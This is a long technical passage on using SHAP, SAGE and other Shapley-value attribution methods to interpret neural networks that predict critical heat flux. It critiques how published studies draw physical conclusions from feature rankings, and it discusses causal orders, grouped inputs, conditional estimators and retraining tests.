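SAGE's developers tested it by training new models on thousands of random subsets of inputs and checking whether a subset's total importance predicted the new model's performance. The correlations for SAGE were 0.99 on bank marketing data and 0.98 on bike rental data. But a much simpler permutation test, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much the error rises, had correlations within 0.003 of SAGE's on all five datasets. The comparison also left out the mean absolute SHAP value, so it doesn't measure how much researchers lose by relying on it.

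With five CHF inputs, SAGE needs no further network outputs, because Kernel SHAP has already calculated the average output for each test and coalition. The engineer only has to compare these averages with the measured CHF. Using squared error in kilowatts as the loss gives most weight to tests with high CHF, while percentage error weights low and high values more equally.

### Importance for the best possible model

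SAGE describes how one trained model uses its inputs to reduce error. A researcher might instead want to know how useful an input is for predicting CHF, regardless of the model. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines this usefulness through $v(S)$, the reduction in error that the best possible model could achieve with only the inputs in $S$.

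- **Marginal importance** is the reduction from one input alone, $v(\{j\})$.
- **Conditional importance** is what one input adds when all the others are available, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})$.
- **Shapley importance** averages what the input adds over all orders.

Marginal and conditional importance are unrelated to the marginal and conditional rules for missing inputs, despite the shared names. Furlong and colleagues in effect estimated the conditional importance of heated length when they trained the pure network without that input.

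The three definitions can disagree completely. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is the product of two independent inputs, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise. A third input, $Q$, is correlated with $Z$ but plays no part in the outcome. With a correlation of 0.9, the values are:

| Input | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
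| $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

No input helps by itself, because the outcome also depends on the sign of the other factor. Losing $Z$ does little damage as long as $Q$ can replace it. $Q$ gets some Shapley importance because it helps when $W$ is known and $Z$ isn't. The conditional column is useful for choosing which instrument to leave out of an experiment, and $Q$ is of interest to anyone who needs a cheap substitute for $Z$.

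Yasenov and Adams-Cohen then simulated data with known importance values and tested how well several kinds of model recovered them. They varied the number of rows, the number of inputs, the correlations and the type of outcome, and repeated each of the 48 combinations 50 times. They estimated marginal importance by retraining models with one input alone, conditional importance by retraining them with one input missing, and Shapley importance with SAGE. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings for a nonlinear outcome. Tabular foundation models are pretrained models that take a new dataset's rows as context, and an elastic net is a linear model.

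| Importance | Tabular foundation models | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.91–0.92 | 0.81–0.87 | −0.03 |
| Conditional | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Shapley | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 | −0.04 |

The elastic net's failure is unsurprising, because a model that can't represent the outcome can't be used to identify which inputs matter for it. The foundation models predicted more accurately than the boosted trees for every type of outcome, but were no better at recovering Shapley importance for this type. Likewise, a more accurate CHF network wouldn't necessarily give a better ranking of the inputs.

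The Shapley results are fairly coarse. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran SAGE only on datasets with ten inputs, and their rank correlations covered four of these datasets. With four inputs, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. They also gave SAGE the true distribution of the inputs, which a CHF engineer would have to estimate. Some of the boosted trees' disadvantage on the other two measures may come from reusing settings tuned for the full set of inputs.

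### Attributions and a network's response

Engineers may also hope that an attribution shows how the predicted CHF would change if an input changed. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of why it might not. In it, a model with one standard normal input $x$ predicts $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$. Its average prediction is zero, so the attribution of $x$ equals the prediction.

At $x=1$ the attribution is +2, yet raising $x$ lowers the prediction. For the same function, the attribution is zero at $x\approx2.41$, but the prediction is falling there by about 2.8 per unit of $x$. Neither result involves dependent inputs or a poor estimate. The attribution correctly explains why the prediction differs from the average, but it doesn't show how the prediction would respond to a change in $x$.

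Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient. Without it, a rule could give zero to unused inputs and split the total equally among the others. They concede that such a rule would be useless for a linear model, but argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative when inputs interact strongly. Additivity has a more practical justification for comparing CHF networks, because explaining the difference between two networks depends on it.

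*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related objection using a logical definition of relevance, in which an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. The paper proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and nonzero for an irrelevant one. This matters to someone who needs a guarantee, but it is less of a problem for someone who wants an average effect, since an input can be essential to a guarantee and still have effects that cancel out on average.

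### Can any attribution method avoid this?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every attribution method that is linear and satisfies the efficiency axiom, as SHAP does. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

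Suppose an engineer uses a rule based on the attribution of pressure to decide whether a network's prediction rises or falls with pressure near a particular test. By the theorem, if the rule answers "rising" at least 70% of the time for every network with a rising response, it must also answer "rising" at least 70% of the time, or arbitrarily close to that, for some networks with a falling response. In the worst case, the rule does no better than ignoring the network and answering "rising" at random 70% of the time.

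The proof works by changing the network's outputs far from the pressure being tested. With pressure as the only input, its attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction. We can keep the network's response around 15 MPa fixed and raise or lower its outputs at 1 MPa. This moves the average, so the attribution can take any value. A network whose output rises with pressure around 15 MPa can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls. Caraker and colleagues showed that rankings can't be stable across certain models, but this problem arises even with a single network.

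The theorem assumes that the background includes values away from the test and that the networks can behave almost arbitrarily there. Neural networks are flexible enough for this in principle, but thousands of measurements constrain a trained CHF network wherever there are data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports this point, finding that common explanations are uninformative under weak assumptions about a function but become informative if one can assume the function is robust or simple. For CHF networks, that assumption is easier to defend in well-tested conditions than in the gaps between them.

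Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the failures occur in ordinary trained networks as well as contrived ones. They trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and used Kernel SHAP to explain 20 cases per network. They tried to infer from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. In almost all of these experiments, the inferences from SHAP were about as accurate as random guessing. Simpler methods based on the network's local slope sometimes did much better.

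The test of direction was harsher than necessary. In a linear model, an input with a positive slope gets a negative attribution whenever it is below average. The experiment's rule used only the attribution, so with symmetric data it would do no better than chance at finding the direction, even for a linear model. Dividing the attribution by the input's difference from its average would recover the slope exactly. This problem with signs doesn't explain the poor results for sensitivity, where the rule used only the attribution's size.

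Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. In their example with ten inputs and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 evaluations detect a small local effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Checking a single CHF input takes far fewer. An engineer could run the network at 20 pressures between 14 and 16 MPa, with the other inputs fixed, and see whether the prediction rises or falls. This takes less than 1% of the evaluations that Kernel SHAP needs to explain the same test with 100 background rows, though it could miss a sharp change between two tested pressures.

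## Can a ranking show what physics a network has learned?

Running a network at 20 different pressures shows how its prediction changes with pressure. It doesn't show whether pressure helps to predict CHF in real tests, or whether raising the pressure in a real tube would change its CHF. Studies that apply SHAP to physical systems often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, although each needs its own.

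### Response, prediction and cause

For heated length, the claims and the evidence look like this:

| Claim about heated length | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network's output responds to it | The network's outputs when heated length changes |
| It helps to predict CHF | Errors on tests kept out of training, for networks trained with and without it |
| Changing it changes CHF | Experiments that change heated length and control the other conditions, or a causal model that such experiments support |

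A SHAP ranking directly shows only how the network responds to its inputs. An input can help a network predict CHF without having a physical effect on it, and heated length may be an example. The pure network is less accurate without heated length, as described earlier, so this input helps predict CHF in these data, but Le Corre and colleagues see no physical justification for the dependence in long tubes. If they are right, a network with a large SHAP value for heated length has learned a real pattern in the data that does not reflect the physics of boiling.

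A causal claim also has to specify what stays fixed. The effect of a longer tube, for example, depends on whether the inlet conditions or the outlet quality stay the same. Similarly, an experimenter who raises the pressure can keep either the inlet temperature or the inlet subcooling the same, but not both, because the boiling point rises with pressure.

### A physics-informed network

*Critical Heat Flux Prediction by Ensemble and Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Gatti, 2024) used SHAP and LIME to compare two networks that predict critical heat flux (CHF). The standard network learned only from measured CHF, while the physics-informed network's training also penalised differences from the W-3 correlation, an older CHF formula for water-cooled reactors.

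| | Standard network | Physics-informed network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 7 | 5 |
| Top two inputs by SHAP | Mass flux, heated length | Quality, pressure |
| Top two inputs by LIME | Heated length, mass flux | Quality, heated length |
| Predicted CHF as diameter rises | Rises | Falls |
| Predicted CHF as quality rises | Rises | Falls |
| Predicted CHF as pressure rises | Rises | Falls |

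Gatti judged the physics-informed network right about diameter and quality, and the standard network right about pressure. The thesis concludes that training put the physics of W-3 into the physics-informed network.

The comparison can't establish this, because the networks also had different inputs. The standard network received the inlet temperature and inlet subcooling as well as the usual five. Gatti trained a better control, a five-input network with the same architecture and no physics penalty, but the thesis doesn't report SHAP values for it. The penalty had a weight of only 0.04, and the mean error on test data was 10.09% with it and 10.13% without. The SHAP rankings of these two networks might have been just as close.

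Another possible explanation is that the standard network used the heat balance. With inlet subcooling as an extra input, it had every quantity needed to calculate CHF as $GD(x\,h_{fg}+\Delta h_{\text{in}})/4L$. In this formula, CHF is proportional to mass flux and inversely proportional to heated length, the two inputs that ranked highest. It also rises with diameter and quality, the two trends that Gatti considered wrong.

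The result for pressure agrees less well with the formula. The formula's output falls as pressure rises when quality is positive, but the network's prediction rose with pressure. However, inlet temperature and subcooling together determine the pressure, so some of the network's information about pressure could have come from those two inputs.

The errors support the same explanation. Gatti's best ensemble of seven-input networks had a mean error of 2.04%, about a fifth of the error with five inputs. The standard network had probably learned much of the heat balance. If so, the network that looked less physical had learned the more exact law, although that law doesn't explain when boiling fails.

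The expected trend for pressure is also questionable. Gatti expected CHF to rise with pressure except near the critical point, at about 22 MPa, and wrote that the data don't come near that pressure. But one subset of the thesis data contains 54 tests at 17.65 MPa, so CHF may not rise with pressure over the whole range of the data.

### Why agreement with textbooks is weak confirmation

Other CHF studies use SHAP to check networks against known physics. In *A Co-designed deep learning framework embedding physical insights for precise prediction*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a network on CHF data for boiling in microchannels. They report that the importance SHAP assigns to its inputs is consistent with the established understanding of boiling.

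Some of this agreement probably came from the choice of inputs. The team had chosen inputs that represent the mechanisms thought to trigger CHF, so almost any of them would look reasonable at the top of a ranking. The network still performed well when the team replaced these inputs with basic properties of the channel, the fluid and the operating conditions, so its accuracy didn't depend on inputs that represent the mechanisms explicitly.

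More generally, agreement is only good evidence if a network that had learned the wrong thing would probably have disagreed. Suppose an engineer has two tests in a tube 8 mm wide and 1 m long, at 7 MPa, with a mass flux of 2,000 kg/m²s and an inlet subcooling of 300 kJ/kg. Only the quality differs, and the predictor is the heat balance:

| Predictor | CHF at a quality of 0.1 | CHF at a quality of 0.3 | Mean absolute SHAP value of quality |
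|---|---|---|---|
| Heat balance | 1,802 | 3,006 | 602 |
| Invented boiling formula | 3,006 | 1,802 | 602 |

Quality has the same size bar in both predictors' charts, so either chart would seem to confirm an engineer's expectation that quality matters. The predictors differ in the direction of their response, so direction is a better test here than the ranking.

A network doesn't always need subcooling as an input to use the heat balance in this way. The five tests shown earlier, for example, all have the same subcooling. In a series like this, a network only has to learn one constant to calculate CHF from the five usual inputs.

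Wang, Shih and colleagues, in *Prediction of Single Channel Critical Heat Flux by Machine Learning Approaches*, use SHAP to suggest that engineers could drop the less important inputs to simplify the network and reduce computation. That requires evidence about how dropping them affects prediction, and a SHAP ranking can mislead. An input may rank low because the network uses a linked input instead. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also warns that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant inputs, which makes them unreliable for choosing inputs.

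Retraining a network without an input measures how much accuracy it loses, but the result still needs interpretation. Gatti removed inlet temperature and subcooling, partly because researchers usually consider them less critical, and found that accuracy fell. The thesis therefore recommends using all seven inputs. But much of the lost accuracy may have come from the heat balance, in which case the seven-input network's advantage is weak evidence that it is better at predicting boiling.

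The abstracts of the Wang and Zhang papers don't give the SHAP variant, the background data, the number of training runs or how linked inputs were handled. Without these details, a reader can't tell how much of either result would hold with different background data or another training run.

### A more cautious study of steel

Karamov and Karamov (2026) drew a much narrower conclusion from SHAP in *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning*. They wanted to estimate the hardness of steel from very shallow dents, which make the metal seem harder than deep dents do. They trained seven models on 703 dents in three steels and tested them on a fourth.

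| | Gatti | Karamov and Karamov |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP variant | Not named | Not named |
| Background data | Not stated | 50 k-means centres of the training rows |
| Data explained | The 80% used for training and validation | 79 dents kept out of training |
| Training runs | One random seed (42) in the listed code | Five seeds |
| Linked inputs | Warns about unrealistic combinations for LIME, but not for SHAP | Interprets credit by groups of related inputs |
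| Conclusion | Training put the physics of W-3 into the network | SHAP is not evidence of a physical mechanism |

Two of their models resemble the hybrid CHF network because they apply a learned correction to a starting value, in this case the measured hardness. Karamov and Karamov explained the final prediction and the correction separately. In one of these models, measured hardness received 57% of the attribution for the final prediction. For the correction, the depth of the dent ranked first with 28%, followed by an exponent describing how the load grew with depth, with 18%. The percentages use mean absolute SHAP values averaged over five seeds.

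They also retrained the model without some of its inputs. Removing depth raised the mean error on the fourth steel from 4.84% to 9.34%, which agrees with its high rank. But removing both the loading exponent and a similar exponent for unloading raised the error only to 5.07%, an increase within the variation between seeds. The original model responded strongly to the loading exponent, but the model retrained without it predicted nearly as well, probably because other inputs carried similar information.

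A model can have a stable ranking even if the pattern it learned doesn't transfer to another steel, as happened with the random forest. The same three inputs led the forest's ranking in all five seeds and received 87% of the credit. Its error on new dents in the three training steels was one of the two lowest among the models, but its error on the fourth steel was the highest, at 10.19%. A small neural network had a less stable ranking but an error of only 4.28% on that steel.

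### Learning the laboratory

The CHF data carry the same risk. Lee and colleagues found that the networks' advantage over the lookup table shrank when both received the same inputs, and mostly disappeared when the team held back whole experimental sources. They didn't use SHAP, but their results affect how an engineer should read a ranking.

A large network can memorise the effects of faulty measurements or of heat escaping from the test rig. Suppose one laboratory's tubes are all 8 mm wide and 1 m long, and its reported CHF values are 5% too high because its rig loses 5% of its heat to the room. A network can learn to add 5% for tubes of that size. Diameter and heated length then partly identify the laboratory.

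Kernel SHAP would correctly attribute the extra 5% to these inputs, because the network responds to them. They would also reduce the error on randomly chosen test data, some of which come from the same rig. Only data from another laboratory would show that the 5% is unrelated to boiling. On such data, Lee and colleagues found that excessively large networks could do worse than the lookup table.

Matching the inputs and splitting the data by source make the comparison of prediction errors fairer, but neither shows which inputs a network uses as a label. An engineer still has to apply an explanation method to the retrained networks to see how their responses have changed.

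### Testing attributions against known answers

Researchers can avoid relying on textbook expectations by creating data for which they know the correct attributions. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 460 ocean cells. The output to predict is the sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so the true contribution of every cell is known.

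They created nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations between cells, each in four sizes from 1,000 to a million maps. They trained ten networks on each combination, 360 in total. They then ran Kernel SHAP with 10,000 evaluations per map, because the results were unstable with 1,000 or 5,000, and compared its attributions with the true contributions.

Stronger correlation made agreement with the true contributions vary much more, but didn't reduce it on average. Some explanations became more accurate and others much less accurate. With a million maps, the attributions were close to the true contributions at every level of correlation.

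Krell and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to the networks, which can reach similar accuracy by using different combinations of neighbouring cells. Their evidence is that running SHAP on whole blocks of cells gave nearly the same results as adding up the SHAP values of the single cells, which they took as a sign that correlation wasn't distorting SHAP.

That check is less informative than it seems. If a model is a sum of one-input functions, the marginal Shapley value of a block always equals the sum of its cells' values, however strong the correlations are. Unrealistic spliced rows don't distort the values in such a model either, because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. CHF depends on interactions, for example between mass flux and quality, so the reassuring result may not hold for CHF models. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may depend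 on the type of function.

Grouping cells into two-by-two blocks did substantially improve agreement with the true contributions, because the networks mostly differed in how they divided credit among close neighbours. This supports Karamov and Karamov's choice to interpret credit by groups. For CHF, though, adding pressure's attribution to quality's would hide the difference an engineer may want to examine.

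They also found that when different networks' attributions agreed with each other, those attributions tended to match the true contributions. They suggest treating low agreement as a warning sign when the true contributions are unknown. That is reasonable, but high agreement is less reassuring, since twenty CHF networks could all agree because they had all learned the heat balance.

### Inputs that help without being related to the target

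Some inputs improve a prediction even though they have no statistical relationship with the target. Statisticians call them suppressor variables because a model can use them to suppress noise in another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one measurement contains the target plus a disturbance, and a second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the target exactly.

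Suppose the target and the disturbance are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The model is $f=x_1-x_2$, and SHAP uses the four possible cases as the background.

| | Target plus disturbance ($x_1$) | Disturbance only ($x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, marginal | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, conditional | 0.75 | 0.25 |

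Under the marginal rule, an input unrelated to the target gets the same bar as the input that contains the target. The conditional rule shrinks the unrelated input's bar but doesn't remove it, because the disturbance becomes informative once the first measurement is known.

Whether crediting $x_2$ is a mistake depends on the claim. The model does respond to $x_2$, and its predictions would be worse without it, but changing the disturbance wouldn't change the target. Wilming and colleagues require an important input to be statistically associated with the target, so they count any credit for a suppressor as an error. That requirement suits someone who wants to learn about the world, but someone using it to check the model would miss part of how the model works.

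The problem goes beyond this example. In experiments on artificial data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP was one of many methods that failed to identify suppressors as unimportant. It also notes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested 16 explanation methods, including a variant of SHAP, on images with small block shapes hidden in noise. Popular methods often did no better than random importance maps or simple edge detectors. Explanations could also differ greatly between network architectures, even though the comparison used only images that the networks had classified correctly. As in the smaller example, the scoring treats the background as unimportant, so a method loses points for crediting background pixels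 even if the network uses them to cancel noise.

### Quality as an effect of CHF

A related problem arises when the target affects one of the inputs. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus noise. A reading of 125 fits a patient with diabetes who ate no carbohydrate as well as it fits a healthy patient who ate 100 units.

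Once a doctor knows a patient's blood sugar reading, learning that the patient ate a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in this example, and the association appears only because both affect the reading, a problem known as collider bias.

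Outlet quality is like the glucose reading. A higher critical heat flux (CHF) raises it, and so does a longer tube. If two tests have the same quality and otherwise match, the one in the longer tube reached that quality with a lower heat flux. Heated length can therefore help a network predict CHF through the heat balance, even if length does not itself affect boiling at that quality. This could explain the dependence on length that puzzled the benchmark's organisers.

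Martin and Haufe's remedy, causal context Shapley values, treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by hand. Setting the glucose reading cuts its link to diabetes and breakfast, so carbohydrate intake gets no credit. Their method needs a causal diagram. It also uses the expected outcome instead of a particular network's output, so it can't be used to compare the pure network with the hybrid.

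### Adding a causal order

Two other versions of Shapley values use causal knowledge to explain a given network. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced, average only over the orders in which causes become known before their effects. If pressure affects quality, pressure has to come first, which leaves 60 of the 120 orders of the five CHF inputs. If diameter, heated length and mass flux must also come before quality, only 24 orders remain. Quality then always comes last and gets credit only for what it adds to the other four.

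Using asymmetric Shapley values can change a ranking considerably. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) applies them to cancer prognosis, where genes can affect survival through the stage of the disease. In a simulation, genes were half as important as disease stage under ordinary Shapley values and twice as important under asymmetric ones. These figures describe the model's explained variance, but the paper uses the same feature orders to explain single predictions.

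van de Wiel and colleagues use the conditional rule, because they consider it inconsistent to account for the direction of a dependence but ignore the dependence itself. Under the marginal rule, changing the order would make no difference at all in a model without interactions.

Causal Shapley values keep all the orders but change the value function. *Null importance* (2026) describes them as replacing the observed distribution of the missing inputs with the distribution that would result from an intervention. If pressure affects quality, setting the pressure changes the expected quality, but setting the quality does not change the distribution of pressure.

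The earlier example with networks A and B, in which each pressure occurs with only one quality, shows the difference. For the test at 0.1 MPa, both networks give these attributions:

| Version | Pressure | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional | −750 | −750 |
| Asymmetric, pressure first | −1,500 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, quality first | 0 | −1,500 |
| Causal, pressure affects quality | −1,000 | −500 |

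The causal row assumes that pressure fully determines quality in these data and that nothing else links them. The credit each input gets depends on the assumed causal order, so an engineer needs to justify that order independently of the ranking.

For CHF tests, it is natural to put pressure before quality, because the experimenter sets the pressure, while the quality follows from the other conditions and the heat flux. But part of the link between pressure and quality in the database comes from which tests the laboratories chose to run. An asymmetric calculation with the conditional rule would treat that part as caused by pressure too. A causal calculation would need a model of how quality responds to pressure alone, which the database doesn't directly provide.

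An experimenter also cannot change the outlet quality without changing something else, such as the inlet temperature or the heating power. The causal version does not account for this when it combines a chosen quality with any pressure in the data. For the other test in the example, it again evaluates liquid water at −711 kJ/kg, and networks A and B get different attributions.

The hardest problem is that CHF, the target, comes causally between two of the inputs, pressure and quality. Pressure affects CHF, and the measured CHF is then used to calculate outlet quality. But the amount of steam near the wall also affects when boiling fails, so quality and CHF influence each other. Ordering the inputs doesn't solve this, because the order doesn't include CHF.

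The inlet set avoids most of these difficulties, because an experimenter can choose all five inputs before the test. If the experimenter sets each one separately, the links between them come only from the choice of tests. Setting one then has no effect on the others, so the causal version gives the same attributions as ordinary marginal Kernel SHAP. Those attributions would still describe each input's effect on the network's prediction, and only new experiments could establish that CHF in the tube responds the same way.

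## Which further tests make a comparison sound?

An engineer can test a ranking without the expense of new boiling experiments by treating linked inputs as one, estimating conditional values, retraining without an input, or plotting the networks' responses. Each test addresses a different weakness of Kernel SHAP, and each can mislead when used alone.

### Treating pressure and quality as one player

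Shapley's rule works for groups of inputs as well as for single ones. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, put each input in exactly one group and let the groups be the players. With $K$ groups, the attribution of group $A$ is

$$\phi_A=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal{K}\setminus\{A\}}\frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{A\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of all groups and $|T|$ counts groups, not inputs. If pressure and quality form one group, the CHF networks have four players and 16 coalitions. The two inputs are then always known together or missing together, so every spliced row takes both from the same real test.

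This removes the disagreement between models that use different members of a closely linked pair. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, $x_3$ is independent of both, and the models are $f=x_1+x_3$ and $g=x_2+x_3$. These are the mean absolute SHAP values under the marginal rule:

| Player | $f$ | $g$ | $f-g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one player | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
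| $x_3$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The group's value for $f-g$ now matches the average gap between the two models' predictions. Networks A and B, which disagreed only on physically impossible states of water, also get the same group attribution, −1,500, for the test at 0.1 MPa.

However, a group attribution can't show how the networks differ in their use of each input in the linked pair, so it doesn't show what happens if new conditions break the link.

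Grouping pressure with quality also doesn't ensure that spliced rows satisfy the heat balance. They can still contain the earlier impossible combination of a long, narrow tube, a low mass flux and a slightly negative quality. The heat balance involves all five inputs, so only grouping all five together would rule out every impossible row. That group's attribution would just be the prediction minus the baseline.

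Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by meaning or by statistical dependence, and trying more than one grouping. In the CHF data, quality correlates more strongly with mass flux than with pressure, so software that clusters inputs by correlation would pair quality with mass flux and leave the steam-table link between quality and pressure broken.

Adding the separate attributions of pressure and quality can give a different result from treating the pair as one player. If an effect requires pressure, quality and mass flux together, each gets a third of it, so pressure and quality sum to two thirds. As one player, the pair gets half. Under the marginal rule, the two calculations agree when no interaction involves more than two inputs. Jullum and colleagues nevertheless report a large difference for a model with only pairwise interactions and independent inputs. The difference should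 have been zero, so it probably came from the random draws they used to estimate each expectation.

### Estimating conditional values

Conditional values avoid impossible inputs in principle, but the engineer has to estimate them. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, an R package, with a Python version, that offers several estimators and accepts groups of inputs.

The Gaussian estimator assumes that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The expected value of a missing input is then its own mean plus a weighted sum of how far the known inputs are from theirs, with weights that depend on the variances and correlations. When input $k$ is the only one known, the expected value of a missing input $j$ follows from

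$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid X_k=x_k]-m_j}{s_j}=r_{jk}\,\frac{x_k-m_k}{s_k}$$

where $m$ is an input's mean, $s$ is its standard deviation and $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two inputs.

If pressure is two standard deviations above average and its correlation with quality is −0.46, the expected quality is 0.92 standard deviations below average. The software draws missing values around this expectation and runs the network on them. But a normal distribution has no limits, so the software can draw a negative tube length, or a quality that is impossible at the known pressure.

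The copula estimator uses ranks to convert each input to a normal scale, draws the missing values on that scale, and converts them back. Every drawn value lies within the range of the data, but combinations of values can still be impossible. The method also misses dependence that reverses direction, as when quality is high at medium pressure and low at both low and high pressure.

The regression estimator fits a model that predicts the network's output from the known inputs alone, without drawing samples. This works because a conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. Five inputs need 30 such models, one for each coalition except the empty and complete ones. The approach is attractive for CHF because the network runs only on real tests. However, the regressions are less reliable where tests are scarce, and a poorly chosen regression can smooth away real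 features of the network.

For real data, researchers compare estimators by the average squared gap between the network's prediction and the estimated coalition value:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^M-2}\sum_{0<|S|<M}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\bigr)^2$$

Even a perfect estimator would not score zero, because a few known inputs don't fully determine a prediction. The score can therefore rank estimators but can't measure how close any of them is to the truth. Jullum and colleagues add that errors in different coalitions may cancel in the final Shapley values, and the score doesn't account for this.

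*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports these scores for two contrasting datasets, among others. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs.

| Estimator | Abalone (mean correlation 0.89, smooth model) | Wine (mean correlation 0.20, random forest) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dependence | 8.679 | 0.145 |
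| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.118 |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.107 |
| Projection pursuit regression | 1.169 | 0.129 |
| Random forest regression | 1.239 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN regression, best version | 1.135 | 0.129 |

On the strongly correlated abalone data, accounting for dependence matters far more than which of these methods is used to do it. On the wine data, the best regression is the one that resembles the model being explained. A neural network for CHF is smooth, so TabPFN or projection pursuit regression would be a sensible starting point.

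Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, tested the estimators on simulated data with known answers. With eight normally distributed inputs, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate once the inputs were correlated, as expected when their assumption holds. Linear regression was the best method for a linear model without interactions but did badly when the model included two interactions. The supplement repeats the tests on skewed data. There, the Gaussian and copula methods did worse relative to the other methods, and errors were often largest for extreme cases. CHF tests cover a very wide range of mass fluxes and tube lengths, so the results on skewed data are probably the better guide.

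In one experiment, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions, while projection pursuit regression took less than two. The Gaussian method spent most of its time running a slow model 16 million times, so the gap would be smaller for a small neural network.

Both CHF networks need the same estimator. With the Gaussian or copula method, the engineer can run both networks on the same draws, and subtracting their attributions then exactly explains the difference in their outputs. Separate flexible regressions for each network don't guarantee this, so it is safer to fit the regressions directly to that difference.

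### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds confidence intervals to a global measure, the share of the variance in a model's predictions that each input accounts for under the conditional rule. The method fits a copula on part of the data and calculates each input's contribution for the remaining rows, then repeats this with the parts rotated. The interval is the average contribution plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

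With 500 rows of independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those inputs fell to 73% and 68%. At 0.6, close to the correlation between mass flux and quality, it was 93% and 78%. More data made things worse in a separate run at 0.9:

| Rows | Actual spread of the estimates | Average standard error | Coverage |
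|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

The paper's explanation is that near-perfect dependence makes the conditional distribution hard to estimate. A simpler explanation that fits these numbers well is that the method samples only 30 orders of the inputs. In this simulation, the first input's contribution is 8.41 if it comes before its partner and 0.76 if it comes after, so the estimate depends on which orders are drawn. Adding rows doesn't reduce this variation. If each of the three parts of the data uses its own 30 orders, this variation alone produces a spread of 0.40. Combining it with the standard errors gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual spread.

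If that is right, the engineer can largely avoid the problem with the CHF networks by calculating all 32 coalitions of their five inputs instead of sampling orders. The paper recommends reporting one importance for a group of inputs when their correlation exceeds about 0.9, or calculating the standard error by bootstrap. In either case, the interval treats the network as fixed, so it covers uncertainty from the limited number of tests but not differences between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

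### Removing an input and retraining

Retraining without an input, often called LOCO (leave one covariate out), measures how much accuracy the training procedure loses without that input. The test uses measured CHF and no spliced rows. But retraining produces a new network, so the result shows what the remaining inputs can achieve and is little evidence of how the original network used the omitted input.

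For linked inputs, the engineer should remove them separately and together. Suppose the pure network has these mean errors, averaged over training runs (the values are invented):

| Inputs removed | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Pressure | 10% |
| Quality | 12% |
| Pressure and quality | 25% |

Removing both inputs raises the error by 16 percentage points, but removing them one at a time raises it by only 1 and 3, because each input can partly replace the other. Single removals can therefore make both inputs look unimportant. Even with both removed, the rise in error can't be used to tell whether quality helped through the physics of boiling or through the heat balance.

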